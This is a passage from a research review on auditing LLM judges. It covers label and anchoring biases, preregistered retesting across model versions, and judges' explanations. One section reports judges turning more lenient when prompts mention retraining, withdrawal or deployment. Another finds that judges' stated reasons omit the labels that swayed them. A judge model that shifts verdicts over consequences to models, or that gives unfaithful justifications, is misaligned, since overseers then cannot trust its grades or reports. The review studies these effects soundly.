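They then followed their own protocol, registering the plan on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven false results on the previous model, GPT-5.4, did not carry over to Grok 4.20. Seven is a small number, and GPT-5.4 wasn't on the registered list of pilot models. Choosing it made little difference, since none of the five false results on the release before it, GPT-5.3, carried over.

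The protocol still stopped at least 60% of false results when the researcher deliberately registered the configuration that looked most likely to succeed. It stopped as few as 50% when only one company's models were eligible. The median wait between a random registration date and the next model release is about 10 days. Waiting for a newer model without registering a configuration would not work as well, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result under some configuration.

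These figures should be compared with a baseline, because most configurations didn't produce a false result on most models anyway. In the paper's full results, about 12% of usable results were false for the reviews and 24% for the diaries. After a false result on one model, the next model also gave one 26% of the time for the reviews and 27% for the diaries. Tuning therefore carried over somewhat for the reviews but hardly at all for the diaries.

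Luck is a likely explanation for the diary results. A hundred coin tosses give 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, and only two of the 44 false results reached the 59% that Thomas and colleagues give as the threshold for significance. A lucky result is unlikely to repeat on any model, so grading new diaries with the same model would probably have exposed most of these results too. The 72.7% is therefore fair evidence that the protocol stops false findings, but weak evidence that models differ in how they respond to a prompt.

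The protocol doesn't seem to suppress real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in most pairs, the next model found the effect again about as often as the original model did.

### What an audit of one model says about the next

The next-model protocol suits research that uses a model to measure something else. The calories in a diary don't depend on which model reads it, so a result that disappears with the next model is suspect. Leakage, however, is a property of the grader, so if an expert label shifts one judge's verdicts but not another's, both findings may be correct. The protocol is still useful for claims about graders in general, but for auditing a grader already in use, running the registered test on that grader with new answers makes more sense.

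Because models differ, even a sound audit of one grader may be a poor guide to its replacement. Sunkavalli had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000 and compared five older models with their successors. Average scores shifted by 19 to 133 points in all five comparisons, with no consistent direction even within one model family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5. A pass mark set for one version wouldn't suit the next, although these are shifts in strictness rather than leakage, and changes in the hosting service's software may have contributed to them.

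*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gives an example closer to leakage. It repeated a study in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. Some judges read about a remorseful defendant who later worked for reconciliation, and others about an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent also varied, favouring either upholding or overturning the conviction. The original researchers considered the defendant's character legally irrelevant, but the judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction more often.

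GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It mostly followed the precedent and showed no significant effect of sympathy. It upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 6 percentage points less often than the sympathetic defendant's, with a 95% interval of roughly −19 to 7 points. This interval rules out an effect as large as the human judges' (35 points), but not a moderate effect in the opposite direction. All 100 decisions concerned a single case.

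Posner and Saran then tested newer models, four of which could read the full case file:

| Model | Sympathy effect at temperature 0.7 | Sympathy effect at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reversed | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | No | Yes |

Four of these eight runs showed an effect, one of them in the opposite direction to the effect in human judges. An auditor who tested only one model would have found no effect with Gemini 3 Pro, a consistent bias with Llama 4 Scout, and a result that depended on the temperature with GPT-4.1.

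The difference from GPT-4o may not be due only to the models, because GPT-4o had room only for summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. None of the seven runs with summaries showed an effect. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising removed the subtle cues about the defendant, but by their own description those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. No model ran with both kinds of input, so the length of the file and the choice of model could each explain the difference. Running GPT-4.1 on both versions would help to separate them.

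The prompt may matter too. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, a sympathy effect appeared (p = 0.012). According to their text, GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of the human judges' pattern. The legal scholar prompt was the only one of at least five reworded prompts to show an effect. Holm's correction for five tests would require a p-value below 0.01, so the effect could be due to chance.

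An audit's result therefore applies only to the model version, prompt and settings tested, and changing any of them warrants a new test. Retesting is usually affordable. Sunkavalli's calls cost about $460 in total.

### Planned checks and checks chosen afterwards

A robustness check repeats a test under another specification, and its value depends on when the auditor chose that specification. If there is no effect and the auditor tries 20 independent specifications, the chance that two or more are significant at the 5% level is 26%. If the auditor names two in advance, the chance that both are significant is 0.25%. So a result that held with two prompts is much weaker evidence if the auditor picked them from many they had tried. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measures how often a researcher could still find a wanted result if it had to hold for at least two prompts or two models. Vaccaro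 makes the same distinction between a study that commits to three models and reports all three, and one that tests six and reports the three that worked.

Sunkavalli's audit contains both kinds of check. In a planned one, Sunkavalli reworded the rubric to see whether the ranking of judges from strict to lenient stayed the same, which required a rank correlation of at least 0.8. The Portuguese version passed at 0.89 and the English version failed at 0.56. Because the check was in the plan, Sunkavalli couldn't quietly drop the failure.

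The unplanned check concerned the halo effect, in which an overall impression of an essay influences its separate scores for qualities such as grammar and argument. In the registered comparison, LLM judges showed more of this effect than trained human raters, by a margin just large enough to count. But the judges had graded Brazilian essays, while the humans had graded English ones. After a reviewer objected, Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays as the humans, and the judges then showed less of the effect. On one set of essays, their median halo score was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters.

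The second comparison is better, even though nobody registered it, because it compares like with like. Sunkavalli admits, however, that the check might never have happened if the first result had gone the other way, and treats the question as open until someone registers the better comparison and repeats it. An auditor who thinks of a better test halfway through can report both results, say which came later, and test again on new answers.

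### What an audit report must contain

Lin's checklist for psychology studies that use language models covers many of the items that a grader audit should report:

- the grader's provider, exact version and settings, and the dates of the runs
- every prompt in full, as the model received it, with the reason for treating each cue as irrelevant
- the dated registration, the history of pilot runs, and every departure from the plan
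- the number of answers and questions, the rule for when to stop collecting data, and the way the analysis handled related answers
- the net shift, flip rate and rerun flip rate, with intervals and the equivalence margin
- the results of the positive controls
- the number of unreadable or excluded replies in each condition
- the results of every specification, with planned checks listed separately from later ones
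- the raw replies and the code

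## Labels about authors and stated consequences in judge prompts

A judge prompt can easily include two kinds of irrelevant context, a label describing an answer's author and a note about what the verdict will lead to. The studies discussed here appeared between May 2025 and May 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Even successive versions of the same model can respond differently, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how any current judge behaves.

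### Labels on pairs of answers

*The Judge Who Never Admits* tests six kinds of label on six judges. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. Two sentences such as "Response 1 was written by a human author" followed each pair. The labels gave the source (human, expert, LLM or unknown), the date (1950 or 2025), or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. Every judge saw each pair with the labels assigned both ways.

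On factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first response 30 percentage points more often when it had the 2025 label than when it had the 1950 label. GPT-4o also preferred an expert to an unknown source by 18 points, and a human to an unknown source by 7. On stories, the shifts in points were:

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over LLM | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
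| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

The date is least relevant to stories, yet that is where Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points.

Age labels also affected choices. Claude 3 Haiku preferred stories labelled as an old author's to those labelled as a young author's by 29 points, and Qwen3 did so by 20. Gender and ethnicity labels had much smaller effects. Gender labels shifted choices by at most about 6 points in either direction, and ethnicity labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 1 point on factual answers and not at all on stories. This may be because developers train models not to discriminate by gender or ethnicity but have had less reason to do the same for dates, though the study didn't test this.

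The small shifts don't prove that the judges ignored these labels. With 100 pairs, if 10% of choices changed, the 95% confidence interval would be plus or minus about 6 points. Llama 3's 8-point preference for stories labeled as written by a Black author, for example, could be real or due to chance.

### Two definitions of the same measure

*The Judge Who Never Admits* defines its verdict shift rate in the methods section as the share of choices that change when the labels swap (a flip rate), but in the results tables as the difference between two selection rates (a net shift). Some of the published values are negative, so they must be net shifts, since a flip rate can't be negative.

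The first version of the study, *The Silent Judge*, confirms this by giving the underlying rates. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs with one arrangement of the date labels and in 42 with the other, and the reported shift is the difference of 30. This version covered only date and source labels, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. Most of GPT-4o's figures are identical in the two papers, so they count as one result, not a replication.

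The definition hardly matters for the large effects. Given those two rates, anywhere from 30 to 86 of GPT-4o's choices could have changed. Even with 86 changes, the 95% interval would run from about 13 to 47 points, well above zero. But opposite changes cancel in a net shift, so the near-zero results for gender and ethnicity rule out only a large consistent preference and don't show that individual verdicts were stable.

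These shifts are also measured between opposite labels, whereas many audits compare a cue with no cue. If the 2025 and 1950 labels had equal and opposite effects, each arrangement would have moved GPT-4o's selection rate by 15 points from its unlabeled level. The figures may therefore be up to twice as large as they would be in an audit with neutral text as the control.

### Nationality labels on political statements

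In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested how source labels affect models' ratings of opinions. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, once with no source and nine times with a stated source, such as "a person from China", for a total of 192,000 ratings.

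With no source, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of rater and writer. The label "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, and most of all in DeepSeek's, by 6.2 points. The drop was larger on international relations:

| Model | Change in agreement on international relations |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not significant) |
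| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

The topics in this category are Taiwan's sovereignty and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The pattern didn't hold for Gaza, where the Chinese label raised DeepSeek's agreement by 1.2 points.

These figures compare the label with no source. Three of the four models also tended to agree less when the prompt named them as the author, so part of each drop may come from naming any source. Comparing "a person from China" with "a person" is a better test of nationality, and Germani and Spitale report that agreement fell markedly in that comparison too. But the results on international relations come from 600 statements on only three topics, so the number of ratings makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

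Rating agreement is also a looser task than marking an answer against a rubric, because the question "how far do you agree?" doesn't specify which considerations to leave out. A judge with a strict rubric might respond less to the same label.

The figures above are from the preprint, and Germani and Spitale later published the study in *Science Advances*. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Spitale describes LLMs as "useful assistants, but never judges". The results support a narrower conclusion. The models' ratings were close to each other until the labels appeared, which is a better reason to hide the labels than to stop using LLM judges. However, the models agreed with over 90% of what they read, so the results don't show that they can judge it.

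### Labels on computer code

Judgments about code are easier to check, because running the code can show which answer is right. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, used 5,352 pairs of responses to programming tasks, each with one correct and one incorrect response. They added notes describing the two responses and always attached the cue they were testing to answer A. The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and a GPT model whose version they don't specify.

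With the Qwen models, they ran each pair with the correct answer as A and again with it as B. Here are Qwen3-4B's results on code generation, with notes calling A a refined revision and B the original draft:

| Correct answer | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with notes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67.5% | 76.7% |
| B | 75.4% | 65.5% |
| Average | 71.5% | 71.1% |

The notes made the judge pick A nearly 10 points more often whether A was right or wrong, and left its average accuracy almost unchanged. Someone who tested only the first row would have concluded that the notes improved the judge. These figures are less reliable because the general-purpose Qwen model gave a readable verdict only about 44% of the time, and the readable verdicts may not cover the same pairs in both conditions.

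Without notes, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B judged code generation barely better than chance, averaging 53% where guessing would score 50%. When the notes described A's tone as confident and B's as hesitant, it picked A about 92% of the time, again whether A was right or wrong. This fits the idea that irrelevant context matters most when the content doesn't settle the verdict.

The same notes made this judge look more reliable. Its verdicts matched between two identical runs 59% of the time without notes and 86% with them. A judge that rarely changes its verdict on a rerun can therefore be consistently following a cue.

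Labels naming the author had mixed effects. When a label credited A to the model AlphaCode2 and B's author was anonymous, GPT's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 86.3% on code repair but fell from 77.5% to 62.5% on choosing the correct software test. A note attributing A to GPT's own model family changed accuracy by less than 1 point on writing and repairing code, and lowered it by 3 points on choosing tests. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT only with the correct answer as A, so these differences could reflect a change in either its preference for A or its ability to recognise correct code.

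One result seems to conflict with the near-zero ethnicity shifts. A note assigning A to "minority groups" lowered GPT's accuracy by 2 to 11 points, depending on the task. Qwen2.5-Coder also picked A about 13 points less often on code generation, whether A or B was correct. But only A had a note, and the control had none, so the strange extra line may have made the judges less likely to pick A regardless of the line's meaning.

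### Notes about what the verdict will lead to

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when a prompt describes the consequences of their verdicts. The judges were three open models: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. They labelled as safe or unsafe 1,520 fixed responses to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and a general one, MT-Bench. Each response was a good answer, a subtly harmful or misleading one, a refusal, or an openly harmful answer.

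The control system prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three versions added a short note under the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". According to the first note, models with low scores would be retrained. According to the second, they would be permanently withdrawn. According to the third, models with high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users.

In the study's headline result, DeepSeek-R1 labeled 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses from HarmBench unsafe with the control prompt but only 23.3% with the note about deployment. On the same kind of response from WildGuard, the note raised the share labeled unsafe from 34.9% to 37.2%. The headline result is likely to be an overestimate because it was picked for its size from dozens of others.

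Gupta and colleagues base their broader claim on 72 combinations of judge, note and set of responses from the two safety benchmarks. They report that the share of unsafe verdicts fell or stayed the same in 58 of them. If each combination were an independent coin toss, a count this high would occur less than once in 1,000 tries.

But a result of no change isn't evidence of leniency, and counting it as such tilts the test towards the conclusion. The detailed figures in the appendix also give 56 such combinations, not 58, and most of the falls come from one benchmark:

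| Benchmark | Fell | No change | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |

The combinations aren't independent either, because all three notes are compared with the same baseline. DeepSeek-V3 labeled one of 150 HarmBench refusals unsafe with the control prompt and none unsafe with any of the notes, so that one verdict accounts for three of the 46 falls. The verdict was wrong, since a refusal is safe, so the "leniency" here made the judge more accurate.

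One way to handle the shared baselines is to average the three notes for each, which leaves 17 falls, 5 rises and 2 zeros. Chance would produce at least 17 falls among the 22 nonzero averages about once in 120 tries. That is still fair evidence of some effect, though weaker than it looks because all three judges graded the same responses. The effect is also small. The main text gives average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each judge and note across both safety benchmarks, but the appendix's figures average only 0.3 to 2.6 points.

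Tests on individual items would help, and the appendix reports McNemar's test for five combinations, all significant. It describes these five as having the largest shifts, but it omits a shift in the opposite direction that is larger than four of them. In that omitted case, DeepSeek-V3's unsafe verdicts on MT-Bench refusals rose by 11.3 points with the note about permanent withdrawal. The five tests add little evidence because the combinations were selected from a larger set, with no correction for that selection.

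Even if unsafe verdicts do fall, the stated consequences may not be the reason. Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of deployment to make the judges stricter, but it mostly made them more lenient. They suggest that training has made models avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. A simpler explanation is that any official-looking note has this effect. The study can't separate the two explanations because it didn't test an equally prominent note about something trivial, such as where the results will be stored.

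### What the judges' explanations reveal

An auditor who relies on judges' explanations can miss leakage, because the explanations often leave out the label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* measures how often the judges' written reasons mention it. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date. On factual answers, Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and education in 58%, while Qwen3 mentioned them in 57% and 76%. On stories, neither of these two judges mentioned either label in more than 13% of its reasons, although that is where Qwen3 had its 74-point education shift.

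A judge's stated reasons need not mention a label that made no difference to its choice. But at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 choices about factual answers changed when the date labels were swapped. Setting noise aside, the labels must have affected the choice before the swap, the choice after it, or both in each of those cases. Accurate reasons would therefore have mentioned the date at least 15% of the time, but GPT-4o's mentioned it 0% of the time.

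The reply format helps explain the gap. The prompt asked for the chosen response first and a brief reason second. A language model writes its output in order, so the written reason can't have produced the choice and is a plausible justification added afterward.

Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict, either. On factual answers, Gemma 3 mentioned ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 46%, yet their net shifts were 0 and −3 points. They may have mentioned the label only to dismiss it, or changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The study doesn't report how often the models mentioned the label when their verdicts changed, which would be more informative than the overall rate.

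A judge that reasons before answering could reveal more, because the reasoning can affect the verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for terms such as "retrain", "decommission" and "millions of users". They report no matches in 4,560 judgments, but their results table covers only about 3,460. They conclude that the notes influenced the verdicts without appearing in the reasoning.

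A keyword search can show only that certain words are missing. The sentence "This is an important audit, so I should weigh it carefully" clearly refers to one of the notes but contains none of the listed terms. A count of zero is also odd, because the list includes ordinary words such as "production", "consequence" and "permanently", some of which should turn up by accident in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The search needs its own positive control, such as a few pieces of reasoning known to mention the note.

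A judge's reasoning sometimes reveals a label's influence. In one of Germani and Spitale's examples, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the source was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". It reasoned that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how often judges' reasoning mentions a label's influence.

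*Faithful or Fabricated?* compares explanations written with and without labels, so it doesn't rely on the explanations mentioning the labels. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries labeled as written by an LLM or by older software. The analysis covers only pairs where the verdict stayed the same, so a changed verdict can't account for a changed explanation. This design is better than a keyword search, but the measurements are hard to trust.

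One measure is whether each explanation is closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or to a description of the other label. Mistral 7B's explanations were closer to the favoured label about 43% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B's were 25% to 35% of the time. The study treats these figures as signs of influence, but explanations unrelated to either label might be closer to the favoured one about half the time by chance. The figures mean little without the rate for explanations written with no labels in the prompt.

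Another measure scores the difference between two explanations as 0 if identical, 0.5 if unrelated and 1 if opposite. The reported averages are 0.75 to 0.81, which would make two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries less alike than unrelated texts. This suggests a mistake in the calculation.

The verdicts didn't always follow the labels. Mistral 7B chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs, and did so again when the labels were reversed. An explanation that matched the label in one of these conditions could therefore misstate why the model chose that summary.

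## Earlier scores and other assessors' opinions in judge prompts

Judges often grade text that a grader has already assessed. In a revision loop, a model writes an answer, a judge scores it, and the model tries again until the score is high enough. If the software keeps a record of the attempts, the judge sees the last score when it grades the new version. In some pipelines, a cheap classifier labels a message and passes both the message and the label to a stronger model for checking. In a debate between models, each model's opinion becomes part of the next one's prompt.

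Some developers also save tokens by sending many items through one conversation, which leaves all the earlier verdicts in the judge's context. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had models judge items either in a fresh conversation or after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. The earlier verdicts shifted the probability of a "no" by about 5 percentage points on average, and the effect was about twice as large on items the model was unsure about.

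A judge's earlier scores can affect its later ones even within a single reply. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score the coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance of news summaries, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. Some correlation is reasonable because good summaries tend to be good in several ways, but this much suggests that GPT-4 was largely repeating its first score.

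A grader's running notes may have the same effect. The exam system in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) updated its assessment after every turn of its conversation with the student and based the final grade on that running assessment. It gave the top grade in 20 of 40 exams, while a judge that read only the transcript and the rubric gave it in 2. The judge was a different model, so the running assessment may not explain the gap.

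### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, and it can occur even when the number is irrelevant. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Unlike the wheel's number, a real earlier score may be informative.

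Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested models with numbers that were related to the question and numbers that were irrelevant. They used a related number when they asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then asked for an estimate. They used an irrelevant one when they put "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. GPT-4o showed clear anchoring on 36.7% of the questions with related numbers and 12.8% of those with irrelevant ones. The 12.8% figure may be too high, because for irrelevant numbers they counted any large enough change in the answer, even one away from the number.

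Confidence seems to protect a model from anchoring more than being right does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, but unsure models yield to it even when they are right. Together with Temkit's result, this suggests that earlier scores influence judges most on borderline answers.

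### Eight judges and 20 fixed texts

The most detailed test of anchoring in judges comes from Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They set five tasks each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering, and had GPT-5.2 write one competent but unexceptional answer to each. Eight judges scored these 20 answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The answers stayed the same while the prompt varied:

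| Condition | Added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Revision note | A note that the answer is a revision |
| Earlier score | The revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and an earlier score |

The earlier score was a random number, so it carried no information about the answer, though the prompt presented it as genuine. It ranged from 0 to only 3.99 because only rejected answers return to the judge in a revision loop. Each judge graded each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 produced a usable score.

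The table compares the earlier-score condition with the baseline:

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −0.44 | −22.29 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −0.67 | −14.40 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −0.25 | −4.40 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −0.71 | −3.06 points |
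| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −0.51 | −8.91 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −0.18 | −5.74 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | −0.09 | +0.13 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | −0.02 | +4.19 points |

Llama 3.2 3B has the largest d even though its scores fell only about a third as far as Claude's, because its scores varied much less to begin with. The change in score is also a poor guide to the change in decisions. Gemma's scores fell by less than a tenth of a point, but it accepted noticeably fewer answers, presumably because many of its scores were close to 4. In a real revision loop, these effects could compound, since each rejection shows the judge another low score.

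The effect was weakest for code review, at −0.047 on average across the judges, and between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other three kinds of task. Temperature made little difference. The effect showed no trend with size among the three Llama models. It was by far the largest in the smallest model, and the study detected no effect in the middle one.

### Why the uncertainty depends on 20 texts

Kapetanovic and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole tasks within each category instead of single calls, because repeated calls on one answer provide little information about other answers. Claude's d implies that its scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6. If all 8,000 calls in each condition were independent evidence, the 95% interval would extend about 0.05 points on each side of the estimate. With tasks resampled, it extends about 0.45 points, so Claude must have marked some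 answers down heavily and others hardly at all.

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, and the evidence is strong for five of them. The other two, for Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B, are only just below zero. Resampling as few as five tasks per category makes intervals about a tenth too narrow, and correcting for this would make those two include zero.

The answers were fairly good, so a judge that started near 5 had more room to move down than up. To check whether this explains the results, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and task with a baseline average of at least 3 and below 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.227 points, so the limited room to move up doesn't fully explain the results.

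### Whether the value of the score matters

Kapetanovic and colleagues used GPT-4.1's token probabilities to measure how likely each digit was to be the first in its score. They chose one creative writing task with a strong effect and ran it at temperature 0. With no added text, the first digit had a 0.926 probability of being 5 and a 0.074 probability of being 4. With an earlier score in the prompt, it was almost certain to be 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. They describe this as a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the added text matters much more than the value of the earlier score.

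The probe doesn't support a conclusion that strong. GPT-4.1's average score with the added text was 4.36, so it must have been giving decimals. When the first digit is almost certain to be 4, we can't tell from its probability whether the decimals depend on the earlier score. A judge that gave 4.1 after an earlier 1.0 and 4.6 after an earlier 3.9 would produce the same result. The probe also worked less well on other models. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weak version of the pattern, and the two larger Llama models hardly responded to the added text.

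In a separate test on one summarisation task, the value of the earlier score clearly did matter, with each extra point raising GPT-4.1's new score by 0.267 points. On a straight line with that slope, the new score is about 3.4 when the earlier score is 1.0 and about 4.2 when it is 3.9. The score with no added text was 4.25, so an earlier score just below the threshold barely lowered the new score on this task.

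Neither test shows which part of the added text lowered the grade. In the creative writing task, the revision note alone lowered the average from 5.00 to 4.80, and the earlier-score condition then added both an attempt number and a score. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a version with an irrelevant number in the same format, such as "File number: 2.7". They also never showed the judges a passing score, so the results don't show whether the judges moved their grades towards the earlier number or were stricter with anything that had failed before.

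### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. An older classifier had sorted the messages into three classes, and human labels showed that it was right only 49.66% of the time. GPT-4.1 first reconsidered the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong:

| GPT-4.1's verdict | No added text | Revision note | Wrong label shown |
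|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake | 21.62% | 22.97% | 11.26% |
| Repeated the same wrong label | 65.77% | 65.77% | 81.53% |

Showing the wrong label cut the number of corrections from 48 to 25. The revision note had almost no effect here, so the label is the most likely cause. GPT-4.1 also repeated two-thirds of the classifier's mistakes even without seeing its labels, so the second opinion was far from independent.

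For the 219 messages the classifier had got right, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%, a drop of 7.76 points with a 95% interval from 3.20 to 12.33. Of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly with no added text, it switched 17 (10.18%) to the wrong label supplied. Some of those 17 might also have changed if the model had been rerun without the added text, which the study didn't test, so the drop in accuracy across all 219 messages is better evidence.

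Every label that GPT-4.1 saw was wrong, so these results don't show that hiding the classifier's labels would make the whole system more accurate. On its own, GPT-4.1 was right on about 49% of the 441 messages, no better than the old classifier. The classifier's real labels might have corrected as many of GPT-4.1's mistakes as they caused.

### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. In one, they told it to analyse each criterion separately before giving a score, and in the other, they warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision details.

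| Effect of the added text | No remedy | Step-by-step reasoning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the summary's score | −0.429 | −0.633 | −0.457 |
| Change per extra point on the earlier score | 0.267 | 0.506 | −0.007 |
| Change in accuracy on the 219 messages | −7.76 points | −5.48 points | 0.00 points |
| Correct verdicts that changed to the supplied label | 10.18% | 13.42% | 4.29% |
| Corrections of the 222 mistakes, before and after | 21.62% to 11.26% | 36.94% to 22.52% | 29.73% to 22.52% |

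With the warning, the value of the earlier score no longer affected the summary's score, but the summary's score still fell as much as before. On the 219 messages, accuracy no longer fell on average, though the interval of −5.02 to 4.58 points does not rule out a moderate loss. Corrections of the classifier's mistakes still fell by about a quarter.

Step-by-step reasoning made the effect on the summary about 50% larger. On messages, it lowered accuracy on the classifier's correct labels from 76.26% to 68.04% before any wrong label appeared. But it made GPT-4.1 better at catching the classifier's mistakes. Even when shown the wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected twice as many mistakes as it did with no remedy.

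Both instructions also raised the summary's score when the prompt contained no earlier score, from 4.25 to 4.46 with reasoning and to 4.50 with the warning. An auditor therefore has to test each remedy with and without the cue. With the warning, the cued score rose from 3.82 to 4.04, which on its own would make it look as if the warning had fixed about half of the problem.

Other studies of anchoring also found mixed results for reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced it slightly on all five test items, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the two reasoning models anchored on the fewest questions, 22% and 25%, compared with 27% for GPT-4o. Telling two small models to think carefully about the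 question didn't help either one.

### Opinions from other agents

When several models work on a question together, a judge may see their discussion as well as the final answer. If the discussion lowers the rating, it may have made the answer worse, influenced the judge directly, or both. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these effects.

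A model answered a question, read the views of six named people, and answered again. The researchers wrote the views so that all six were right, all six were wrong, or three were right and three were wrong. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, once without seeing the six views and once with them. The answer was identical both times, so any systematic change in the ratings had to come from the judge.

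The views affected the answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, a separate classifier estimated the probability that each answer supported a particular wrong claim. The average was 14.2% when the model simply answered twice, 32.6% after six wrong views and 9.0% after six right ones. Wrong views raised the probability more than right views lowered it, although it also had less room to fall.

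To measure the effect on the judges, Guerra and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the tendency to give a high rating is

α(θ − β) + γd

Here θ is the quality of the answer, β is the judge's strictness, and α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only when the judge sees the six views, with d equal to 1 if all are right, 0 if they are split and −1 if all are wrong. A positive γ means that the judge rates the same answer higher when the people around it were right and lower when they were wrong. The estimates for TruthfulQA differ in direction:

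| Judge | γ | Odds of a higher rating after six right views |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.637 | × 1.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.008 | × 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 | × 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.172 | × 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.237 | × 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.327 | × 0.72 |

The estimates for the two OpenAI models come from separate fits, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable with the others. The difference in sign between Mistral and Gemma is more important, and it held on two other benchmarks. Using Mistral to measure how much damage wrong opinions do would overestimate it, because Mistral also gives answers lower scores for the opinions that appear with them. Using Gemma would underestimate it. Averaging the two judges' scores could hide both effects.

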